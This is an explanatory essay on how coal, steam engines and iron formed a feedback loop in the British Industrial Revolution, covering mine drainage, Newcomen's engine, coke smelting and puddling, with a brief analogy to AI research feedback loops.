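# The coal, steam and iron feedback loop of the Industrial Revolution, and whether AI and compute form a faster one

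## What was the coal, steam and iron loop?

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from muscle, wood and hand tools to coal and machines, which happened first in Britain, roughly between 1760 and 1840. Three of its central industries supplied one another. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which let miners dig deeper and raise more coal. Ironmasters used the coal to smelt iron, and engineers used the iron to build steam engines. These industries formed a feedback loop, in which an improvement in one could improve the other two and, through them, lead to further improvement in the first.

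The loop had three main links and a shortcut:

- From engine to coal: a mine takes in more water as it deepens, and an engine could drain it more cheaply than horses. At Griff Colliery, near Coventry, drainage by horses cost £900 a year. After the owner bought an engine the yearly bill fell below £150, leaving aside the price of the engine.
- From coal to iron: ironmasters baked coal into coke and burned the coke in their furnaces, in place of charcoal made from wood.
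- From iron to engine: founders cast the engine's cylinder in iron, which was cheaper than the brass of the earliest engines.
- From coal straight back to the engine: the engine burned the mine's own coal, so cheaper coal meant cheaper pumping even if the price of iron never moved.

The Griff figures come from *The Triumvirate*, an essay on the early history of steam, which also describes some smaller links. Engines blew fresh air into mine shafts, for example, and later drove the bellows of iron furnaces. In *Power to the People*, a history of energy in Europe, Kander, Malanima and Warde (2013) call a cluster of growth built around one fuel and its machines a "development block". They treat coal as the first modern one.

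One ironworks shows most of the loop on a small scale. In 1708 Abraham Darby, who had a brass business in Bristol, leased a derelict furnace at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire and fired it with coke. After his death in 1717, his partners began making parts for engines that drained coal pits in Warwickshire. By 1722 the works was casting whole engine cylinders, and it sold ten before the decade ended. In the early 1740s Darby's son installed a steam engine at the works to pump water back upstream, so the furnace could run through the summer, when the stream was too low to rely on.

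### Heat, motion and the kinds of iron

A fire can warm a room or boil brine, but it cannot lift a bucket or turn a wheel unless a machine converts its heat into motion. Economic historians therefore distinguish heat from mechanical energy, the energy that pushes, lifts and turns things. In 1712, Thomas Newcomen built the first successful machine for converting heat into mechanical energy. In his atmospheric engine, steam condensed under a piston and air pressure drove the stroke.

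Coal could replace wood easily wherever a wall of metal or brick stood between the fire and the goods, as it does under a salt pan or a dye vat. Iron was harder, because in a furnace the fuel and the ore lie mixed together. Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, and the carbon in the fuel has to take the oxygen away:

3C + 2Fe₂O₃ → 4Fe + 3CO₂

Other substances in the fuel can also pass into the metal, and the sulphur and phosphorus in raw coal spoil it. Charcoal avoids this problem. Colliers make it by burning wood slowly under a covering of clay until little but carbon remains. Baking coal in a similar way drives off its volatile matter and much of its sulphur, leaving coke.

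The furnace also determines what sort of iron comes out. In a blast furnace, where bellows force air through the fire, the iron absorbs carbon and melts at a much lower temperature than pure iron would. This iron contains 3 to 5 per cent carbon and is very hard but brittle, according to *The Revolution in Metallurgy*, a set of university lecture notes (Munro, 2012). Founders could pour it directly into moulds to make cast iron, which was good for pots and cylinders. They let most of it set in rough lumps called pigs, and this pig iron went on to a forge. There workers heated and hammered it, burning off carbon until 0.1 per cent or less remained. This produced wrought iron, also called bar iron, which bends where cast iron would shatter. A ton of pig iron yielded about three quarters of a ton of wrought iron.

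### What did each job in 1700

| Job | What Britain used in 1700 |
|---|---|
| Warming houses | Coal in London, firewood in much of the country |
| Boiling salt, burning lime, firing bricks and glass | Coal |
| Drying malt for beer | Coke, from the 1640s |
| Smelting and refining iron | Charcoal |
| Working furnace bellows and forge hammers | Water wheels |
| Draining coal mines | Mostly horses |
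| Ploughing, spinning, carrying goods by land | People and animals |
| Carrying goods by sea | Sails |

The historian E. A. Wrigley, writing for the economics website VoxEU, estimates that coal already supplied half of all the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of the eighteenth century. But it supplied only heat. Muscle powered almost everything that moved, with a little help from wind and water. According to the essay *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels*, coal overtook firewood in the early seventeenth century, about a hundred years before Newcomen's engine. So the loop cannot explain why the English adopted coal. They used it to keep warm and to heat their pans and kilns, and they were already digging nearly three million tons a year when the steam engine arrived.

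### Wrigley: why growth did not stop

In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, Wrigley asks why the growth of the Industrial Revolution did not end, as all earlier growth had. He thinks this question is more important than how growth sped up, which is the focus of most histories. His answer depends on what he calls the organic economy, which gets almost all its energy and materials from what plants grow each year. In such an economy, land supplied food, wool, leather and timber. It also supplied mechanical energy, through the food that people and horses ate, and the heat for smelting, through charcoal made from wood.

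The supply of land was fixed. When the population grew, farmers had to plough worse soil or work the existing fields harder, and each extra worker added less than the one before. When the cloth trade grew, it needed more sheep, which took land from corn or woodland. Thomas More complained in Tudor times that sheep were eating up men. Growth in one trade made land more expensive for every other trade, and this negative feedback held growth back. Adam Smith and David Ricardo both described the mechanism and concluded that an economy must eventually stop growing.

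The supply of wood limited how much iron Britain could make with charcoal. Wrigley estimates in *The Path to Sustained Growth* that a ton of bar iron made this way took about 30 tons of dry wood, and that an acre of woodland grew about one ton a year. Making a ton of bar iron every year therefore required 30 acres of woodland. If woodland had covered 30,000 square miles, about a third of Britain, it would have supported about 650,000 tons of bar iron a year. By 1850 British ironworks were making 2.5 million tonnes of iron a year, according to the Economics Observatory, a research website. Even if all of that was pig iron and a quarter of it was lost in refining, the remainder was nearly three times what the woodland could have supported.

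Coal is mined from underground, so it takes up very little farmland. By Wrigley's figures, one ton gives roughly the heat of two tons of dry wood, so a million tons of coal a year supplied as much heat as two million acres of trees. An ironmaster who burned coke left the woodland for others to use. Growth in one trade could now make it easier for the next to grow, which is positive feedback. For example, coal and ore were so heavy that mine owners and manufacturers needed better transport routes, which then brought cotton and other goods to wider markets. *Spread of the cycles*, a paper on feedback in human history, counts this among the loops that drove the Industrial Revolution.

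Heat alone was not enough, because the land that fed people and horses still set a limit as long as muscle did the pulling and lifting. Kander and colleagues argue that fossil fuel removed the constraint of land, and that machines, mostly driven by coal, removed the constraint of muscle. Wrigley considers the Industrial Revolution complete around the middle of the nineteenth century, because steam had by then become industry's chief source of mechanical energy.

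Ironmasters could grow their own wood on managed plots, and historians no longer believe that a national "timber famine" forced them to turn to coal. Munro, who thinks fuel costs did matter, agrees that wood shortages were largely regional. Wrigley's argument still holds because it concerns how far the charcoal iron trade could have expanded, not whether it was short of fuel in 1700. Economic historians remain divided on the separate question of whether Britain could have industrialised without coal.

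### Allen: why the machines paid in Britain

People also needed a financial reason to build steam engines. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, the economic historian Robert Allen argues that only in Britain could they expect to get their money back. Wages there were remarkably high and coal remarkably cheap, so a machine that burned a lot of coal to save some labour was profitable at British prices but lost money almost everywhere else.

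In a lecture with the same title, Allen (2010) explains what "high" means. Measured in silver, eighteenth-century British wages were higher than those in almost any other country. They were also high relative to the cost of living, as a labourer in north-western Europe earned about four times what a family needed for bare subsistence. Finally, they were high relative to the price of capital goods and, especially on the coalfields, the price of energy. Of the cities Allen compares, Newcastle had the cheapest energy in the early 1700s and Beijing the most expensive, followed closely by Paris. When British manufacturers copied the French method of making plate glass, the director of the French works could not see how they would compete while paying for their workers' meat and beer. But English coal cut their fuel bill to a sixth of the French one.

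Allen then divides the history of each machine into two stages. The first was a radical invention that used a lot of whatever was cheap in Britain and at the outset barely covered its costs even there. The second was decades of small improvements, in which engineers saved whatever they could, even coal, which was plentiful in Britain. A pumping engine of 1727 burned 44 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, while the best engines of 1847 burned about 3. By then the price of coal hardly mattered, and manufacturers in other countries adopted the improved engine, the first version that was profitable at their prices.

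High wages alone don't explain the steam engine, because wages were also high in the late Middle Ages and no engine followed. Allen replies that the eighteenth century also had the skills and the science. About 6 per cent of English adults could sign their names in 1500 and 53 per cent in 1800, and only in the seventeenth century did experimenters in Italy, Germany and France establish that air has weight and that condensing steam leaves a vacuum. The Dutch are harder to explain, because more of them could read and ships brought coal to Amsterdam at almost the London price. But they had no coalfield, so they had few flooded pits to drain and no fuel at pithead prices to drain them with. This suggests that coal mattered more than wages in the development of the engine.

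Allen's account also shows that the loop needed a push from outside. Foreign trade enlarged London from about 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700. The city's demand for fuel drove up the price of wood, and by about 1580 charcoal cost twice as much as coal for the same energy. (Munro dates the lasting price gap some fifty years later.) The coal trade grew large enough to have deep mines only after coal became the cheaper fuel, and deep mines made an engine worth buying.

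### Loop strength and generation time

The effect of the coal, steam and iron loop depended on how much of an improvement came back after one circuit, and on how long the circuit took.

The first quantity is the loop strength. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making engine power 1 per cent cheaper lowers the price of coal by 0.5 per cent, that coal 1 per cent cheaper lowers the price of iron by 0.5 per cent, and that iron 1 per cent cheaper lowers the cost of engine power by 0.4 per cent. The strength of the loop is the product of the three:

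0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1

At a strength of 0.1, a tenth of the first gain returns after one circuit, a tenth of that tenth after the next, and so on. For any strength *s* below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − *s*) times the first, so an initial saving of 1 per cent grows to about 1.11 per cent at a strength of 0.1 and to 10 per cent at 0.9. At exactly 1, every circuit returns the full gain, and improvement continues with no further help from outside. Above 1, each return is larger than the last. The shortcut from coal to engine has its own strength, which adds to that of the longer route through iron.

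One weak link can make the product small, even when the others are strong. Estimates for historical loops are rare. *Spread of the cycles* cites a gain factor of about 0.25 for a loop in pre-industrial farming, in which more people produced more inventions and those inventions made it possible to feed more people. If that factor is read as a loop strength, the loop would turn a first gain of 1 per cent into 1.33 per cent, which is amplification but far from self-sustaining growth.

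The second quantity is the generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI research, by analogy with population growth, the spread of disease and nuclear chain reactions. His simplest example is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. Turning up the amplifier makes each step larger, while moving the microphone closer to the loudspeaker shortens the time between steps.

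The steam loop ran through mines, furnaces and workshops, each of which someone had to finance and build. Newcomen's engine dates from 1712. Coalbrookdale made its first whole cylinders in about 1722, and in the early 1740s it began using an engine to keep its furnace running in summer. It therefore took about thirty years for the engine to help make iron at Coalbrookdale, which was an unusually well-placed ironworks.

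## How did the first steam engines drain coal mines, and why did they pay almost only there?

Rain soaks down to the water table, below which the cracks and pores in the rock are full of water. A pit that stops above the water table stays fairly dry, but water seeps day and night into one that goes deeper. On a hillside, miners could dig a tunnel, called an adit, from the workings out to the valley, and the water ran out by itself. But an adit can't drain anything lower than its mouth, so once the coal above that level was gone, miners had to lift the water out.

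The power needed to drain a mine depends on the amount of water and the height of the lift. One horsepower, a unit that James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton later made standard, raises 33,000 pounds by one foot in a minute. That brings up 33 gallons a minute from 100 feet, but only 11 from 300 feet. Horses tire, so a colliery that worked them in eight-hour shifts needed at least three for every horsepower supplied round the clock.

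Before steam, investors lost fortunes trying to drain coal mines. An old account reprinted in *The Industrial Revolution* describes a Master Beaumont, who brought £30,000 and many "rare Engines to draw Water out of the Pits" into the coal trade and spent all the money within a few years.

Mine owners in central Europe had a better method, the water wheel. The *Stangenkunst*, a system of water-powered pumps, appeared in Saxony and Slovakia around 1540, and by 1600 it could drain mines 700 to 800 feet deep. The British never managed to adopt it, according to Nuvolari's *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (2004). The historian Graham Hollister-Short puts England 100 to 150 years behind the best European practice at the end of the seventeenth century. J. R. Harris, another historian, thinks the gap was smaller and that many British mines were badly placed for water power. Either way, steam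 faced weaker competition in Britain than it would have in Saxony.

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and meant it to drain mines. He filled a closed vessel with steam and cooled it from outside. The steam condensed, and air pressure pushed water up into the vessel from below. More steam then forced the water out through a higher pipe. Air pressure could raise the water only 20 to 30 feet, and steam from the boilers of the time could safely push it only about as far again. A 300-foot pit would have needed at least five of these pumps, one above another. Savery's pump worked better for small jobs above ground, such as supplying fountains.

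### One stroke of the Newcomen engine

In 1690 the French inventor Denis Papin described a tube with a piston in it and a little water at the bottom. Heating the tube made steam, which raised the piston. When the tube cooled, the steam condensed and air pressure drove the piston down. The one tube served as boiler, working cylinder and condenser, and it was far too slow to be useful. Newcomen gave the boiler a vessel of its own. He also hung the piston from one end of a rocking beam and the rod of the mine pump from the other. A full stroke of his engine went as follows:

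1. The heavy pump rod pulls its end of the beam down and so draws the piston up. Steam at ordinary air pressure flows from the boiler into the cylinder below the piston.
2. When the piston reaches the top, the steam valve closes and a jet of cold water sprays into the cylinder.
3. The steam shrinks to a small amount of water, which leaves a partial vacuum under the piston.
4. The top of the cylinder is open, so the air presses the piston down. The beam tips, and the pump rod rises with its load of water.
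5. The jet stops. Fresh steam blows the leftover water and air out of the cylinder, and the next stroke begins.

The beam opened and closed the valves. Because atmospheric pressure pushed the piston, the boiler never had to hold high pressure, which made the engine very safe. The pump was down in the shaft, so the limit on suction no longer mattered, and a longer rod could reach deeper water. No workshop could yet bore a large cylinder accurately, but a leather disc on the piston, with a layer of water on top, kept the air out well enough.

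The engine's main fault was that Newcomen had separated the boiler from the cylinder but still condensed the steam inside the cylinder, which therefore had to be heated and cooled several times a minute. The jet of cold water cooled the metal along with the steam, so much of the next charge of steam condensed on the cold walls before it could fill the cylinder. Operators soon found it cheaper to keep the cylinder warm, which saved coal but left a poorer vacuum, so the air pushed the piston with less force.

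How much coal this wasted can be worked out for an engine of ordinary size. Kanefsky, in *Steam Engine Building in the Eighteenth Century*, describes a database of early engines that he began compiling in the 1970s. Kanefsky lists nine colliery engines dated 1750 with a known cylinder width, and the middle one measures 42 inches. A piston that wide has an area of about 1,385 square inches. Suppose the air pressed on it with a net force of 7 pounds per square inch, about half its full pressure, and that the piston made twelve six-foot strokes a minute. The engine's power was then:

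1,385 × 7 × 6 × 12 ÷ 33,000 ≈ 21 horsepower

Allen's figure for 1727 is 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, so this engine burned about 920 pounds of coal an hour. Even a boiler that lost half the heat would have made over 5,000 pounds of steam from that coal, but filling the cylinder 720 times an hour takes only about 1,500 pounds. On these assumptions, less than a third of the steam filled the cylinder, and most of the rest condensed on cold metal. Overall, less than 0.5 per cent of the heat in the coal became useful work.

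### The fuel bill

Running at full load day and night, the 42-inch engine would burn about ten tons of coal a day, and the cost of that coal depended on where the engine stood.

Fuel could cost next to nothing at a colliery, because miners brought up a lot of coal dust and small pieces that nobody would pay to have carted away. Allen quotes the engineer John Theophilus Desaguliers, who wrote in 1744 that colliery engines ran on "the Refuse of the Coals, which would not otherwise be sold".

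Engine owners away from the coal mines had to buy their coal. Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann (2011), in *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800*, use prices from about 1800 to divide counties into those with cheap coal and those with expensive coal, with the boundary at roughly 14 to 16 shillings a ton. (There were 20 shillings, written 20s., in a pound.) London and Cornwall were both expensive, so an engine owner there probably paid at least 16 shillings a ton.

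| Where the engine stood | Price of a ton of coal | Ten tons a day | A full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colliery burning its own refuse | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Cheap-coal county, buying at the top of the range | 14s. | £7 | About £2,600 |
| London waterworks or Cornish tin mine | At least 16s. | At least £8 | At least £2,900 |

The totals are rough because the prices date from half a century after the engine, and few engines ran at full power all year. But adjusting the prices would not remove the main difference, which is that some owners had to buy coal for their engines while others could burn coal they could not sell.

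An engine burned about 172 tons of coal to supply one horsepower day and night for a year. At 14 shillings a ton, that coal cost £120. If three horses could do the same work in shifts, the engine saved money only when each horse cost more than £40 a year to keep, even before counting the price of the engine.

Griff Colliery ran its engine for less than £150 a year. At 14 shillings a ton, that sum would have bought only enough coal for an average of about 1¼ horsepower, which is very little for an engine. The saving at Griff therefore depended on coal worth far less than the market price.

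Steam engines also paid at some tin and copper mines in Cornwall, where coal had to be brought in by ship. Nuvolari and his co-authors think it highly likely that Newcomen put up an engine at the Wheal Vor tin mine in 1710, two years before the engine usually counted as his first. No others followed in Cornwall until the 1720s, but by 1800 the county had acquired 75 Newcomen engines. Tin and copper sold for far more per ton than coal, so a rich mine could afford a fuel bill that would have ruined a poor one. Cornish owners also had an especially strong reason to want an engine that burned less coal, and they were among the quickest to buy Watt's.

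### Where the engines stood

In 1980 Kanefsky and his colleague John Robey published a list of 2,191 engines built in Britain by 1800. Harris had earlier estimated 1,330. Kanefsky has since expanded the list to more than 2,500 engines, plus over 200 for which the evidence is inconclusive.

These are counts of engines built, and many of the engines had probably stopped working by 1800. The dates are also inexact, because for 38 per cent of the entries Kanefsky knows only when someone first reported the engine. At an early colliery, that could be many years after it was built. The largest gap in the records is in the small factory engines that foundries made from the late 1780s, so any count probably slightly overstates mining's importance at the end of the century.

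About half of all Newcomen engines stood at coal mines, according to EBSCO's *Steam Engine is Developed*. The share may have been higher in the middle of the eighteenth century. Kanefsky's database dates 22 engines to 1750, all of them pumps. Fifteen were at collieries and five at tin, copper or lead mines. Of the other two, one supplied a London waterworks and one was at a country house in Cornwall.

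Engine building was slow at first. Savery's patent was so broad that it covered Newcomen's design, and Parliament had extended it to 1733. After Savery died in 1715, a company took over the rights and charged users up to £350 a year, more than twice what Griff spent running its engine. Builders put up about four engines a year until the patent expired and about eleven a year over the next four decades. High royalties may well have held the engine back, as historians generally argue, but builders' growing experience may also explain some of the increase.

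The table below shows six of the counties that used the most steam power. The "spread" column is explained after it.

| County | Coal | Newcomen engines by 1800 | Spread, in years | Boulton and Watt engines by 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northumberland | Cheap | 163 | 70 | 20 |
| Durham | Cheap | 103 | 75 | 18 |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | Cheap | 100 | 44 | 22 |
| Lancashire | Cheap | 85 | 38 | 74 |
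| Cornwall | Dear | 75 | 42 | 56 |
| London | Dear | 44 | 79 | 77 |

Northumberland and Durham, the two counties of the north-eastern coalfield, had nearly a quarter of the country's Newcomen engines. South-eastern England, which had little coal, had hardly any outside London.

### How fast, and how much the price of coal mattered

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. A few people adopt them early, then many do so at once, and finally almost everyone who wants one has it. Nuvolari and colleagues fitted such a curve to the running total of engines in each county with at least ten of them. Its simplest form is:

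N = K / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

Here N is the number of engines built by year t, K is the ceiling that the total approaches, b is the year when it reaches half of K, and a sets how fast the total rises. The "spread" in the table is the time the total takes to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of K, which is ln 81 divided by a. In Durham a was 0.059, which gives a spread of 75 years. Across the counties the spread averaged 68 years for Newcomen's engine and 18 for Watt's.

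Some of the estimates behind the averages are very shaky. Durham had built 103 engines by 1800 against an estimated ceiling of 112, so the data cover nearly the whole curve. Cumberland had built only 23, but its fitted ceiling is 564, with the halfway point in 1878, when probably nobody was still ordering Newcomen engines. The three economists used a lopsided curve where it fitted better, and the choice of curve can matter a lot. In his earlier thesis, Nuvolari used a simpler method and got 76 years for Lancashire, twice the later figure. For Durham and Northumberland, the two methods give results within three years of each other. It seems safe to say that Newcomen's engine took about seventy years to spread through the north-eastern coalfield, but the speeds for the textile counties are much less certain.

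To test the effect of coal prices, Nuvolari and colleagues compared the number of steam engines installed in 84 counties between 1775 and 1800, controlling for coal output, water wheels, blast furnaces, textile mills, population and local steam patents. A county with expensive coal installed 6.2 fewer Newcomen engines and 3.6 fewer Watt engines than an otherwise similar county with cheap coal. Their coefficients imply that it installed about one seventh as many Newcomen engines and about a quarter as many Watt engines. Among the 41 counties with a recorded coal price, each extra shilling per ton was associated with 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines, while the effect on Watt's more fuel-efficient engine was too small to distinguish from zero.

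Coal was cheapest where it was mined, so a low price might only show that there were pits to drain. Controlling for coal output solves only part of this problem. Skills mattered too. Local craftsmen usually built the Newcomen engines, and each additional steam patent held by someone in the county was associated with about 0.4 more of them.

County averages also hide local differences in coal prices. Gloucestershire counts as a county with expensive coal, yet it had 49 Newcomen engines. Some of them, such as those at the Hanham and Soundwell collieries near Bristol, stood on a coalfield, where the county average is a poor guide to the local price. *Transport networks and the adoption of steam engines in England and Wales* (Bogart, Bottomley and colleagues, 2017) located 1,688 engines by parish or town and found a strong overlap with the coalfields. In its preliminary results, a parish was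 more likely to get an engine after 1770 if it had coal, lay on the coast or was close to a turnpike road or a navigable waterway. The paper estimates that one horse could move almost eighty times as much by canal barge as by wagon on the old roads. Better transport would therefore have let some places without a mine buy coal at a price they could afford.

### Why few engines ran abroad

The engineer Mårten Triewald built several Newcomen engines in north-east England before he built one at Dannemora, an iron mine in his native Sweden. The Dannemora engine was not very successful. Lack of know-how is an unlikely reason, since few people had more experience than Triewald. Dannemora had no heaps of waste coal, which fits the fuel argument, but one disappointing engine isn't enough to prove it.

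The number of possible customers is better evidence. Britain already produced 80 per cent of Europe's coal by 1700, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Coal Mining in the British Industrial Revolution*, so most of the pits that could fuel an engine with their own waste coal were British. Many of the deep mines elsewhere were metal mines, and the best of them already had good water-powered pumps. This fits Allen's argument that the engine paid only at British prices.

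### What pumping changed underground

Coal seams usually slope. Miners began where a seam came to the surface and followed it down until water stopped them. An engine pumping from the lowest point of the workings could drain everything above it, because the water ran down to the pump. The owner could then continue down the same seam or deepen the shaft to reach another. The 42-inch engine described earlier could raise about 230 gallons a minute from 300 feet, or 115 gallons from 600 feet. Horses could in principle have done the same work, but at three horses per horsepower, a colliery would have needed more than sixty and had to feed them even when its coal wasn't selling.

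The same amount of water comes into a mine whether the miners raise a thousand tons of coal or twenty thousand, so a colliery that raised more coal paid less per ton for pumping. Suppose that Griff raised 20,000 tons a year (an invented figure). The £900 a year it had spent on horses would then have come to nearly 11 pence a ton, and the engine to less than 2 pence, at 240 pence to the pound. The top royalty of £350 a year would have raised the engine's cost to about 6 pence a ton. At half the output, all of these costs per ton would double.

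Pumping's share of the cost of coal roughly determines how much better engines could lower that cost, and so how strong the link from engine to coal was in the loop. If pumping makes up a tenth of the cost of a ton, making pumping 10 per cent cheaper lowers the cost of the coal by only 1 per cent, an elasticity of 0.1. As engines improved, this share probably shrank, leaving less to save.

That calculation applies to a pit that would have stayed open anyway. Where horses could not keep up with the water, owners without an engine would have had to abandon the seam, so all the coal that came out of it was a gain. The national effect depends on how much coal was still easy to reach. Clark and Jacks (2006), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1869*, conclude that output grew mainly because demand rose, and less because of innovations in mining. They believe that the same expansion could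 have happened at any time before 1760. But Newcomen's engine had been draining pits for nearly fifty years by 1760, so the early engines may still have been necessary for that expansion even if Clark and Jacks are right.

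## How did coal come to make iron, and how much cheaper did iron become?

Cheap coal did not help the iron trade in 1700 because ironmasters could not yet smelt ore with it. Raw coal contains sulphur, which makes iron crumble under the hammer while hot, a fault smiths called red-shortness. It also contains phosphorus, which makes iron cold-short, meaning that it snaps when cold. Many coals also soften and swell in the fire, which blocks the flow of air through the furnace.

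Coking cured some of these faults by removing much of the sulphur and fusing the carbon and ash into hard, porous lumps that let the air through. The limestone that ironmasters added to the furnace to form slag took up some of the remaining sulphur. The phosphorus stayed, so ironmasters still had to choose their coal and ore carefully.

Coke also caused a new problem. Iron ore and coke ash both contain silica, the main ingredient of sand. In a very hot furnace, carbon takes the oxygen from silica much as it does from iron oxide, and the silicon dissolves in the iron:

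SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

Pig iron made with coke contained more silicon than pig iron made with charcoal. One explanation is that charcoal furnaces ran cooler. Munro, following the economic historian Charles Hyde, says instead that coke smelted the ore so fast that the silicon had no time to burn off.

The silicon in Abraham Darby's coke iron made it better than charcoal iron for casting. Silicon makes the carbon in cooling iron separate out as soft flakes of graphite, and the castings came out smoother, with fewer holes and cracks. But to make wrought iron, a forge had to burn off the silicon along with the carbon, which took extra fuel and time and wasted some of the iron. Coke iron was therefore worse than charcoal iron for making wrought iron, which accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of demand in the early eighteenth century.

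### Why coke smelting took forty years to spread

Darby successfully smelted iron with coke at Coalbrookdale in 1709. From the 1720s to the 1740s, other ironmasters built 22 new charcoal furnaces and, by Munro's account, no coke furnaces. But in *The Production of the Iron Industry*, a chapter of his thesis on the English iron trade, Peter King finds that other founders began using coke pig iron for castings after Darby's patent expired in 1721. Forges did not use much of it until about 1755.

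Hyde rejected three claims by T. S. Ashton, who wrote the standard history of the industry in the 1920s: that Darby had kept his method secret, that he was lucky in his local coal, and that his early iron was poor. Darby wrote openly about the process, and any of his partners or workmen could have passed it on. Staffordshire had coal just as low in sulphur, and later ironmasters managed with worse. Hyde also found no evidence that the quality of the iron improved much before other ironmasters adopted the method.

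Hyde's own explanation is cost. Darby at first spent about £7 to make a ton of pig iron, while some charcoal furnaces made it for £5 to £6. By the 1730s coke pig iron cost less than £5 a ton, but it cost more to refine, which cancelled out the saving. The saving did not become large enough to cover the extra refining cost until the 1750s.

Existing furnaces delayed the change further. Around 1720, a charcoal furnace making 360 tonnes a year had costs of £2,054, or £5.70 a ton, and charcoal made up 71 per cent of this. Charcoal, ore and furnace labour together came to about £5.09 a ton, and the rest went on rent, repairs, clerks and sundries. The owner of such a furnace had no reason to replace it unless he could make coke pig iron for less than about £5.09 a ton, including the cost of building the new furnace. If he sold to forges, he had to make it for even less, because coke pig iron cost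 more to refine. At an extra 10 shillings a ton (an invented figure), the limit would have been £4.59. A newcomer who didn't already own a charcoal furnace could switch to coke sooner. Between 1750 and 1770 ironmasters built 27 coke furnaces and shut 25 charcoal ones.

Allen classes the coke furnace as one of the radical inventions that were barely profitable at first, so he gives more weight to the small improvements that followed. Hyde gives more weight to fuel prices, because coke became cheaper while charcoal became more expensive. Munro adds that coke became cheaper largely because Newcomen's engines had drained the mines. If so, the feedback loop between coal, steam and iron ended the delay in adopting coke.

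The price evidence for that last step is weak. In Munro's own index, the price of charcoal rose by 9 per cent between the 1710s and the 1760s, but the price of coal rose by 20 per cent. The prices come from Cambridge and Westminster, where carriage made up much of the cost of coal, so prices may have moved differently for an ironworks beside a pit. Still, coal prices in the index hardly moved between the 1710s and the 1730s, while the cost of Darby's pig iron fell by more than a quarter. The Coalbrookdale works probably learned to use less coke per ton of iron, or to waste less coal in making the coke, as Allen's account would predict.

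### How steam engines came to blow the furnaces

Ironmasters who had switched to coke still relied on water wheels to work the bellows. A typical furnace ran for only 30 to 40 weeks a year, because streams ran low in summer and sometimes froze in winter. In the early 1740s, Coalbrookdale installed an engine that pumped water back to the wheel in summer. Pumping was the only job that anyone yet trusted an engine to do, and the wheel still gave the bellows their steady motion. A furnace running for 50 weeks instead of 35 would make over 40 per cent more iron without being any larger.

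The next improvement was a stronger blast of air. Coke is denser than charcoal and burns less readily, so it needs air at higher pressure. Around 1760 the engineer John Smeaton, working at the Carron ironworks in Scotland, replaced the leather bellows with pistons that pushed air out of cylinders, though water wheels still drove them. In 1776 one of Watt's first engines began driving the air pumps at a Shropshire furnace belonging to John Wilkinson, whose boring mill made Watt's cylinders. According to Munro, the steam blast reduced the cost of coke in the furnace by a third.

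An engine now drove the furnace directly, which completed the link from steam to iron. Hyde disputes the view of many historians that the steam blast also ensured that coke replaced charcoal. The dates support him, because ironmasters had built the 27 new coke furnaces by 1770, six years before Wilkinson's engine.

Steam probably did more to make furnaces bigger. Charcoal crumbles under the weight of the ore in a furnace taller than about 25 feet, but coke can support a taller load. A large furnace is also a poor investment if it stands idle for four months of the year, and steam kept it running through those months. King estimates that the average charcoal furnace made 450 to 470 tons a year around 1750. By Munro's figures, the average coke furnace made 1,500 tonnes in 1815, and many made twice as much.

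An ironmaster with an engine no longer needed a fast stream or a large wood. But he needed about ten tonnes of coal for every tonne of iron, so it was cheaper to build next to a coal mine than to carry the coal. By 1815 South Wales, Staffordshire and Shropshire were making about three quarters of the country's iron.

### Getting coal into the forge

More coke pig iron did not immediately lead to more wrought iron. Forges still refined pig iron over charcoal, and an average forge made only 150 to 200 tons a year. In the 1740s more than half of the bar iron used in England came from abroad, mainly Sweden and Russia.

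John and Charles Wood patented the first successful way round this in 1761 and 1763. They melted the pig iron over coal to burn off the silicon, let it cool, and broke it into small pieces. They then heated the pieces in closed clay pots lined with lime, which took up the sulphur while the pots kept out the coal smoke. Munro, again following Hyde, says this "potting and stamping" reduced the cost from £15 to £12 a ton and accounted for about half of Britain's output by 1780. King thinks half is much too high. He estimates from a list of ironworks drawn up in about 1790 that the process yielded only 2,000 tons of bar iron in 1779, roughly a tenth of the total. It spread quickly after 1784, when an important patent on an improved version was close to expiring, and by 1786 it yielded 10,000 tons.

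Henry Cort, who had an ironworks near Portsmouth, got rid of the pots. He patented grooved rollers in 1783 and the puddling furnace in 1784. Peter Onions developed a similar furnace independently. In Cort's process:

1. Coal burns at one end of the furnace, and a low wall separates it from the pig iron. The flames pass over the wall, and the arched roof reflects their heat down onto the metal.
2. The iron melts, or nearly does. A workman called a puddler stirs it with an iron rod through a small door, which brings fresh metal to the surface, where the silicon and then the carbon burn off.
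3. Pig iron melts at a little over 1,000°C, but pure iron melts at about 1,535°C. As the carbon leaves, the metal therefore stiffens into a spongy mass, even though the furnace is as hot as before.
4. The puddler works the mass into a ball and drags it out, and a hammer squeezes out much of the slag.
5. Workers reheat the lump and pass it between the grooved rollers. These press out more slag and shape the iron into a bar, replacing most of the hammering.

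The process did not work well at first, and Cort had to lower his price. A Gateshead firm agreed in 1784 to pay him 20 shillings for each ton it made. By 1788 Richard Crawshay, who ran the Cyfarthfa works at Merthyr Tydfil in South Wales, was paying only 5 shillings a ton. King (2018), in *The zenith of iron and the transition to mild steel*, credits Samuel Homfray, another Merthyr ironmaster, with the solution. In about 1791 Homfray added a hearth that refined the pig iron before it went into the puddling furnace. Coke pig iron contained a lot of silicon, so refining it first left less for the puddler to burn off.

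Output per puddling furnace at Cyfarthfa rose from 171 tons in 1789 to 375 tons in 1793. This was close to the most one furnace could make, because a man could only stir and lift so much hot iron. Attempts to mechanise the stirring mostly failed, so an owner who wanted more wrought iron had to build more furnaces and hire more puddlers. By the 1860s the Dowlais works, also at Merthyr, had 150 puddling furnaces. Steam helped more with the rolling, and Wilkinson fitted one of Watt's engines to a rolling mill in 1788.

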